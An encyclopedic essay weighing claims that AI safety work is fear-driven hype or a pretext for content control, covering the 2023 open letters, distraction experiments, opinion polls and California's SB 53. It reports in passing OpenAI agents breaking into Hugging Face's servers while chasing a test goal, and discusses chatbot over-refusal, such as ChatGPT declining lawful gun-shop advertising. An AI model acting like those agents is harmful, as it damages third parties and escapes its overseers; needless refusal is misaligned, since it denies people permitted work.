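# Critiques of AI safety work as fear-driven hype and as a pretext for controlling content

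## The two charges and how to test them

AI safety work is the research, advocacy, release decisions and product restrictions intended to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People do this work at companies that build the systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), and at universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. Some of it concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of it concerns more everyday matters, such as whether a chatbot will talk to a child about sex or help someone break into a computer.

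Critics make two charges against AI safety work. The hype charge is that its advocates frighten the public by exaggerating danger to sell products, win favorable regulation or make themselves important. The pretext charge is that "safety" is a respectable name for deciding what people may ask, read and make. Some critics make both charges. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) writes that there is no evidence that AI will destroy the human race, and that the remedy some people propose would hand the government control over speech and publication. But either charge can be true without the other, because a company can use a real danger as a pretext, and people can spread fear of an imaginary danger without any interest in controlling speech.

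### Who calls the danger hype

Hype is a claim about a technology's power or danger that goes beyond the evidence for it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) uses a strict definition, under which a claim about what an AI system can do is hype unless reproducible research or a derivation from theory supports it. Hype in this sense need not be false, since an unsupported forecast may still come true.

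Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the related term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so advertises its power. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes his targets as critics of technology. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives an example from the debate over emotion-recognition software. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. But whether the software can read emotions at all is disputed, and a warning that assumes it can helps vendors sell it to employers and criminal investigators.

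Later writers applied the word to the industry itself. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues from the left that a warning about a machine able to end humanity also implies the machine deserves an enormous share of society's money. The warning even implies a reason to build it, since conscientious people had better get there before others do. Seymour accepts that the researchers who warn of extinction believe what they say, so his version is harder to answer than a charge of fraud. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* adds that studies going back to the 1940s found that an argument convinces sceptical and educated people better when the speaker admits its weaknesses.

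Academic critics examine the vocabulary of AI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coins the term "glosslighting" for using an everyday word in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience hears the everyday meaning while the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one. One of its examples is "alignment", which the public hears as a promise of moral harmony between machines and people, while engineers mean that a system scores well on some measure of human preferences. Glosslighting requires only that the effect be foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intend to deceive.

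The charge also comes from people who want AI built faster. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a regulated firm shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by burdening its rivals. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, sums up the accusation as a claim that one company uses safety talk as a commercial tactic, and says this claim is convenient for accelerationists, who want as few limits on AI as possible.

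Rival executives make the charge too. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* notes that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that as well.

These critics cannot all be right about the technology. Seymour holds that a large language model has no more goals than a thermostat. On this view, researchers speak of its "goals" because doing so predicts its output, and then start treating the figure of speech as a cause. The Straits Times, while accusing Anthropic of marketing, calls the company's evidence on Mythos "unsettling", because the model found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Accelerationists, who want fewer restraints on AI, generally think it important enough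 to race for. If they are right, the companies may overstate AI's danger but hardly its power, whereas if Seymour is right, the race is largely a waste of money. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the abilities of recent systems and the corporate usefulness of extinction talk as separate matters of dispute, and people combine their answers in many ways.

Seymour's argument about goals also settles less than it seems to. According to the newsletter Big Technology, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) exploited security gaps at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal set by a test. Philosophers can fairly ask whether the agents really "had" that goal, but the damage to Hugging Face's servers was the same either way.

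### Three claims inside the hype charge

The word "hype" combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that the risk is overstated. Only evidence about the systems can show this: how they behave in tests, what has gone wrong in use, and how earlier warnings turned out. For extinction, there is little evidence either way. Big Technology calls the percentages that laboratory employees quote guesswork made to look mathematical. That is as good a reason to distrust a figure of zero as a figure of 10 percent. A critic who shows that nobody can calculate the risk has shown that the number is unsupported, but not that it is too high.

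Another claim is that the speaker gains from the warning, which can be checked against sales, investment, hiring and the wording of laws. Bristow and colleagues describe how talk of existential risk can help a company by making its product look powerful, attracting staff and investors, and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance towards a hypothetical machine. Media companies gain an audience. Big Technology disputes that AI companies gain overall, since the warnings have brought calls for hearings and for pauses in data-centre construction just when the laboratories need rapid growth to justify their valuations. It adds that individual whistleblowers do gain, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. A warning may well please investors and alarm voters at once, so "the industry gains" is too broad a claim to test. A testable claim has to specify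 who gained what from which statement.

The last claim is that the statement does harm, whether or not it is true and whatever its motive. Evidence for this would be money moved from one problem to another, a bad law, or measurable public fear. Fast Company cites a March 2026 poll by the broadcaster NBC, in which 57 percent of respondents said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and partly blames the chief executives' gloomy messages. The poll cannot show that those messages contributed, because people also dislike AI for other reasons, including job losses, cheating and energy use, as the same article says. And if a warning is true, it should cause some fear.

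### What a motive proves

Most arguments about hype begin with the speaker's interests. Logicians caution against drawing a conclusion about a claim from its origin alone, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, with an example that fits the AI companies well. Factory owners produce studies showing that their pollution is within the law, and the studies may be sound even though they serve the owners' interests.

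This caution has a limit, which Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* with the example of a person who forms beliefs by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Learning where the beliefs came from removes any reason to rely on them, but it doesn't show that they are false, because the toy is right about half the time. A belief's origin would be evidence that it is false only if the source were wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Wishful thinking is unreliable in the same way as the eight-ball, so a motive may discredit someone's testimony without settling whether the claim is true.

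How much a company's motive matters depends on what outsiders can check. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a forum essay with almost the same title as the textbook chapter, points out that people accept a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for moves, even though they can't repeat the search. They trust the process instead of checking the result. A company that describes a dangerous model but doesn't share it is asking for similar trust, so its commercial interest is a good reason to want independent tests. Once independent testers have published their results, the motive matters much less.

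The rule applies to every party. An investor who expects to profit from unregulated AI has a motive for calling the danger imaginary. Sincerity doesn't prove a claim either. Klement gives the example of a politician who loses campaign money by taking a position on gun control, and who deserves credit for courage but may be wrong about guns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, which strict rules could hold back.

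### The pretext charge and the word "safety"

The strongest form of the pretext charge is about power. A handful of companies mediate a growing share of what the public reads and writes, and they set the limits themselves, so whoever gains influence over those limits gains influence over speech. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a research group, told the journalist Tim Keary that safety can serve as an excuse for censorship. He gave the example of China, where officials cite safety when they ban content that undermines "the core socialist values". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) says that the people who policed disinformation on social media are returning as AI experts. The worry is not limited to one party. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, some critics of the administration feared that it would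 use safety evaluations to hold back models whose answers it considers "woke".

To judge any of this one has to know which safety is in question, because the word covers at least five concerns.

Loss of control is the concern that AI systems could escape human direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company NAVER's framework, which describes the extreme case as severe disempowerment of the human species. NAVER lists misuse separately, as people deliberately using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Other companies also include cyberattacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as avoiding *unintended* harm, but notes that influential reports use "safety" for the whole range of risks from advanced AI.

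The protection of minors has its own literature. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) surveys measures for child-facing systems, from filtering harmful content to matching the text to a child's reading level. Another concern is legal compliance. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists breaches of privacy and unauthorised use of intellectual property among the safety reasons for moderating a model's output, and laws on speech differ between countries. The last concern is a company's brand. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the categories that safety systems use, and those in Aegis, a scheme from the chip maker NVIDIA, range from the grooming of children to swear words. A swear word from a chatbot harms hardly anyone, so a business that filters it is probably doing so for its customers' comfort and its own reputation.

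Some people would widen the meaning of "safety" further. Bristow and colleagues note that reserving it for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety issue for the people it misidentifies.

People who make the pretext charge move between these concerns partly because users meet all of them in the same form. A chatbot may decline a question about nerve gas, a sexual story and a joke about a politician in much the same apologetic words. Providers add to the confusion when they put a catastrophic danger and a matter of taste under one heading, because the seriousness of the first then lends authority to the second. Critics make the reverse move. Dossier's *The 'Trust and Safety' Regime Wants Its Power Back* begins with the election spending of groups that want AI regulated, passes to social media's rules on coronavirus posts, and concludes that the AI safety movement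 wants authority over dissidents. The word "safety" links these steps. Philosophers call this equivocation, which means using a term in one sense at the start of an argument and in another at the end.

Foundation for Freedom Online reasons similarly about METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It cites the views of METR's chief executive on open borders and METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which receives much of its money from the US government. Neither fact shows that METR has ever tried to decide what a chatbot may say. Arguing from safety measures to content control is sometimes legitimate, though. A licensing office set up to prevent cyberattacks could refuse a licence over politics, as Platformer's critics feared. That is a prediction about how officials will use a power, and a case in which they refused a licence for political reasons would be evidence for it.

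### How providers restrict a chatbot

A company that offers a chatbot to the public can limit it at several points. It publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may use the product for. Anthropic's policy, for instance, forbids both facilitating child exploitation and generating sexually explicit content. The company has to enforce the policy by other means.

The company also trains the model to refuse. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, and some of the examples show it declining. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned topics, so it may answer a question one day and refuse the same question the next. Over-refusal means refusing a request that is harmless or that the provider's own policy allows.

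The provider can insert hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, before each conversation. The model receives these instructions together with the user's words. They may tell it to avoid a subject or to treat every user as a possible minor. A business that builds a product on the model can add instructions too.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests, answers or both. A typical classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be dangerous, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, harmless requests that the classifier treats as dangerous. Instead of blocking a flagged request, the provider can use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model than the one the user chose. The provider can also close the account of someone who breaks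 the rules repeatedly or seriously.

| Restriction | What the user can see |
| --- | --- |
| Usage policy | The published rules, but not how staff interpret them |
| Training to refuse | The refusal, but seldom the rule behind it; a deliberately vague answer may pass unnoticed |
| Hidden instructions | Nothing, unless the provider publishes them or somebody extracts them |
| Safety classifier | An interrupted or missing answer, sometimes with a notice; rarely the threshold |
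| Fallback | The change of model, if the product announces it; otherwise perhaps a weaker answer |
| Account ban | The ban, often with no more than a general reference to the policy |

Even a careful outsider may be unable to find out what a classifier looks for. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* reports that the developers of WildGuard, a freely available classifier, published a name and some counts for its category of sexual content but no definition.

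### Five questions about a restriction

Since users see so little, a single refusal is weak evidence of anybody's purpose. Five questions help to get further.

1. What exactly did the provider block, and does the block recur when other people make the same request?
2. Does the stated reason fit what the provider blocked?
3. Who decided: the company, a legislature, a court, or an outside group that put pressure on the company?
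4. Did the provider tell the user that a restriction was at work, and why?
5. Would a narrower measure have served the same purpose?

The best sign of a pretext is a restriction that doesn't fit its stated reason. But a needlessly broad restriction may just be clumsy, built in a hurry or by a company more worried about lawsuits than about annoying its customers.

Townhall's *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (2026), whose title refers to the Second Amendment right to bear arms, describes a case to which both charges can be applied. Gennifer Hesseling, who owns a gun shop in Ohio with her husband, had used ChatGPT for her advertising without trouble until it refused to help with a campaign for gold-plated pistols that she could lawfully sell. In her paraphrase, the chatbot acknowledged having done such work before and said that it could no longer do so. She did not learn the reason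 for the restriction, so the refusal cannot be checked against it.

The writer Lee Williams, who first told the story, links the change to Everytown, a gun-control group that had sent recommendations to AI companies shortly before. The timing alone does not prove this. Florida had sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had helped to facilitate a mass shooting, and legal caution would explain the refusal equally well. Townhall's columnist tried similar questions and did not meet many of the same obstacles; ChatGPT readily recommended a suppressor for his rifle. But asking for advice as a buyer is different from asking for an advertisement as a seller, so his experience does not refute hers. Testing the claim would require submitting her request many times from several accounts and asking OpenAI which rule it applied. Under a narrower policy, OpenAI could refuse advertisements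 aimed at minors or at buyers who want to avoid a background check, and keep helping licensed dealers with the rest.

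## The open letters of 2023 and the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 brought the idea that AI might end humanity from specialist circles into the news. Critics replied that such talk is itself harmful because it frightens people and draws attention away from damage AI already does. Two political scientists have since tested the claim about distraction experimentally. The claim about fear has to rest mostly on opinion polls, which show what people worry about much better than why they worry.

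### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a pause if the companies could not quickly agree on one that outsiders could verify. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter never uses the word "extinction". It asks whether people should risk losing control of civilization, but also whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over everybody's jobs. Its proposed reforms include legal liability for harm and watermarks that identify synthetic images and text.

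The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and Hendrix (2023) describes it as funded and advised by Elon Musk. Musk signed the letter, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the well-known computer science professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the end of March, including the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and the total later passed 31,000. Some of the executives who signed stood to gain from a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, because it would have held OpenAI back while its competitors caught up, but the professors had no obvious stake of that kind.

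The second letter was a single sentence, released on 30 May by another non-profit group, the Center for AI Safety. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, also signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. The statement calls for no specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training larger models. On the day of its release, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

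### The reply from the critics of language models

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter within days. The letter cites their paper on the harms of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" is dangerous, and the four objected to this kind of phrase. In their reply, published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they call the letter "fearmongering and AI hype". They argue that inflated language leads people to trust a chatbot as if somebody were behind its words, and that it shifts responsibility from the company to the machine.

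The four argued that the letter ignored harms already happening: companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products, synthetic media reproduced old prejudices, and a few firms were gathering power. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants who face "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering a chatbot's output.

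Their statement that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The letter mentions propaganda and jobs, and the four welcome its proposal for watermarks. But it leaves out the workers and artists whose labour went into the systems. The Future of Life Institute responded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power also deserve work, and that these are "not mutually exclusive challenges". On hype, it said it assumed that machines as capable as people were possible, but granted that it might be wrong.

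The complaint spread quickly. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to a *Nature* editorial, quotes the editors as writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and warned that these fears must not distract policymakers. The same article also reports a complaint from poorer countries that rich ones worry about hypothetical future suffering and overlook what people elsewhere already suffer.

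The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms is convenient for companies that expect rules for their future models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said existing problems deserved full attention and called many predictions about AI speculative.

Legislatures have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets, so critics argue that spending them on extinction risk leaves less for present harms, such as welfare software that discriminates. But people alarmed by one danger of AI may also become readier to believe in the others, and only evidence can show which effect is stronger.

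### What extinction headlines did to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) looked for evidence of this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

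Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

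Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers asked about capability (whether AI would or could cause the problem), likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). They asked about capability in the first experiment, likelihood and impact in the second, and all three in the last.

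The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on each rating. The P value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The P values here include a correction for the number of hypotheses, because testing dozens will produce a few striking results by luck.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Corrected P |
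| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
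| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of how likely present harms were or how capable AI was of causing them. In February, the headlines raised the capability rating for present harms too, though the evidence for this was weaker in June.

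In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction argument predicts, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment did not repeat it. The uncorrected P value of 0.45 suggests that the June data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely there. The experiments differed in two ways that might matter. Half the May participants were British, while the June participants were American, and people rated one statement of each kind in May but all of them in June. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and a little weaker than their title.

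In June, participants generally rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and immediate harms as more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. People probably answer such scales loosely, since taken literally these ratings would mean that an existential catastrophe would matter about as much as biased software or lost jobs. That is a reason not to give much weight to a difference of a tenth of a point in either direction.

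The study measures public concern soon after people read five headlines, so it cannot show the effect of months of coverage. It also doesn't cover legislators, funders and editors, whose attention the critics mostly had in mind. These groups have to choose which risks to focus on, whereas a survey respondent can rate every risk as very worrying. If a Senate committee had dropped a hearing on police software to hold one on superintelligence, this experiment would not have detected it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

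### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument by writing out its assumptions. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a defence of his employer's position. Readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves, but its choice of examples deserves more caution.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves; (c) AI companies steer discussion towards future risks; (d) politicians direct their proposals at AI that may exist one day.
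2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

The third step follows from the first two. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody if it existed.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index Report. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about AI, and that there is no evidence the worry led to the investment. Their explanation is simpler, but talk of all-powerful machines may also have contributed to a smaller extent. Nobody has measured that contribution, and Seymour would also need that measurement to support his claim that doom is a sales pitch.

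On executives, the paper points out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the May statement, and that executives in other industries dominated policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Both points are true, but a list of signatures doesn't show who got meetings with ministers. The paper concedes that companies lobbying for self-regulation could well distract from current harms, but blames ordinary commercial behaviour for that.

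Their evidence about companies' framing is the thinnest. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's image generator unacceptable, and that OpenAI employees complained of agreements that stopped them from warning regulators. An apology for a broken product is little evidence of how a company lobbies, and a company can silence its staff about danger while its chief executive talks about it in public. Incentives are a better argument, because a company that frightens people to avoid regulation is likely to get more of it. This fits polls such as the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

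The paper's evidence is strongest on politicians, because laws leave a record. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If the distraction argument were right, we would expect the opposite. Newsom did sign a narrower law on such models a year later, but that doesn't show that lawmakers neglected present harms.

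The second premise treats attention as a fixed quantity. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it isn't always fixed. They cite findings from 2023 that internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread that year, and that foundations kept funding groups concerned with present harms. These findings don't rule out distraction, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about losing control of a machine may think that effort irrelevant.

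The reconstruction combines four effects into one premise, which fails if any of them is false, but a critic needs only one to be real. A critic could give up (a), (c) and (d), keep the claim that executives crowd out everyone else, and still have an argument. So far that argument lacks a measurement, such as a count of hearings or grants before and after the spring of 2023, compared with a field that the letters did not affect. In lawmaking, where there is at least a public record, the examples count against the critics.

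### The case that the danger is imaginary

People would argue less about distraction if they agreed about the danger. Extinction risk deserves attention if it is real, and otherwise attention to it is wasted even if it takes nothing away from anyone else. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, therefore attacks the warnings themselves, especially the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on a chain of events in which an AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, becomes far more intelligent than any human, and turns out to have goals fatally at odds with ours.

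El Louadi writes that none of this had happened by November 2025, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first step. Attempts at self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a round or two, and human researchers had conceived every major advance. Performance rose smoothly as companies added computing power, without a sudden acceleration. Progress was also getting more expensive. By his figures, annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. He adds that four firms had come to control 90 percent of computing power, and that talk of superintelligence distracted the public from them.

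Some of this argument was weak when he wrote it. Yearly gains on MMLU have to shrink as models approach 100 percent, the highest possible score. The sixty years are weaker evidence against Good's prediction than they seem. The prediction was about machines able to design better machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close, so there was little reason to expect it to have come true.

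The events of 2026 cast doubt on another premise. El Louadi finds no sign of autonomous agency in current systems and says, without citing a measurement, that the rate of catastrophic failures has fallen by orders of magnitude. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident makes it hard to claim that nobody has observed harmful goal-seeking by AI systems, but it doesn't confirm the book he attacks, since the agents were not superintelligent and nobody died. His data on self-improvement stop in the third quarter of 2025, and he grants that they cannot rule out a later acceleration. In a field that moves this fast, a claim that something has never happened needs rechecking every few months.

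El Louadi also lists distraction among the "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk, along with regulatory capture and a public resigned to present harms. He offers no data for any of them and doesn't cite Hoes and Gilardi, whose results had appeared seven months earlier. His concern about concentrated computing power doesn't depend on these claims, and it would be just as serious if the fear of superintelligence turned out to be justified.

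### Whether the warnings frightened the public

Americans have become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the longest survey series, in which Pew asks people how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
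| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults the question in June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the changes since 2023 are too small to mean much. The wording of the question also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, but that more Americans were negative than positive in every survey.

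Nearly all of the rise in Pew's figures came between 2022 and 2023. That timing fits the theory that the open letters frightened people, but it fits equally well with the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which let millions of people see what the technology could do and imagine how it might affect their work. After 2023 the figure hardly moved, although the warnings continued and grew louder. If advocates were driving it, one would expect some change. But Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

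Other polls do show a recent rise in concern about AI, mostly about the harms that critics of the 2023 letters wanted people to worry about. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac survey from March in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before. Seventy percent expected fewer jobs, up 14 points, and nearly two-thirds thought AI would make education worse. Most people opposed a data centre in their own community, chiefly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Birnbaum notes that other surveys show growing concern about misinformation.

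Fear of extinction is common too. The Center for AI Safety's press release of May 2023 cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll came before the center's one-sentence statement, so the statement cannot have caused that result. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned about a threat to human survival, though people using AI to hurt others was the greater worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same order of worries that month, and found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects. The 61 and 73 percent figures don't show a trend because they come from different questions. Asking whether AI might threaten human survival also suggests the idea to people who may not have considered it, and they can say they are "concerned" without acting on it.

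YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question over time. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was 44 percent among conservatives. Warnings from scientists and executives were available to both groups. The poll can't show whether those warnings persuaded only liberals or whether something else raised their concern, such as growing distrust of technology companies or of the government that oversees them.

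Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributes the fear to AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. That is plausible given the timing, since the article appeared amid the industry's extinction warnings of September 2026. But the news that summer was frightening enough without them. TechRadar's article on Pew's results mentions AI "escaping testing and wreaking havoc" in passing, as something its readers already know, and still names job loss as people's main fear.

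None of these polls links the trend to safety advocates, which would require following the same people over time and recording which warnings they had seen. The nearest thing to causal evidence is the experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which five headlines about extinction raised belief in AI's capacity for existential harm. So the warnings can probably frighten people somewhat, at least briefly, but we don't know whether they explain a large part of three years of worry.

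Some safety advocates also warn about unemployment. Birnbaum remarks that the public's fears mirror warnings from inside the industry, citing Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. Amodei had also signed the extinction statement.

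## California's SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic has repeatedly asked legislators to regulate companies like itself, and its critics say it wants the rules because they will hurt its competitors. This argument became public in October 2025, two weeks after California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), an Anthropic-backed safety law for the largest AI developers. Motives are hard to verify, but readers can tell from the law's text which companies it burdens.

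### The exchange of October 2025

The dispute began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its policy work. Clark compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thinks people who look closely at AI will find a "real and mysterious creature". He argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them, so nobody fully understands the result. He also wrote that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI had begun to write parts of the software for its own successors.

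Clark observed in the essay that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which is close to what his critics accuse him of wanting. But he ended by telling people who worry about jobs, children's safety or badly behaved AI to force laboratories like his own to publish what they know, and he did not ask for licences.

David Sacks replied the next day with his accusation of fear-mongering. Pietsch reported that he also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, says the post came from frustration that had been building for months. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak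 in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

"Principally responsible" overstates Anthropic's role in SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and trade unions and children's charities supported it. The state senate first passed it 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final senate vote of 29 to 8. Still, Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

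Clark called the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic had turned to California only because Washington was slow, and he compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought modest rules now would help prevent the kind of harsh, reactive regulation that he believes damaged nuclear power.

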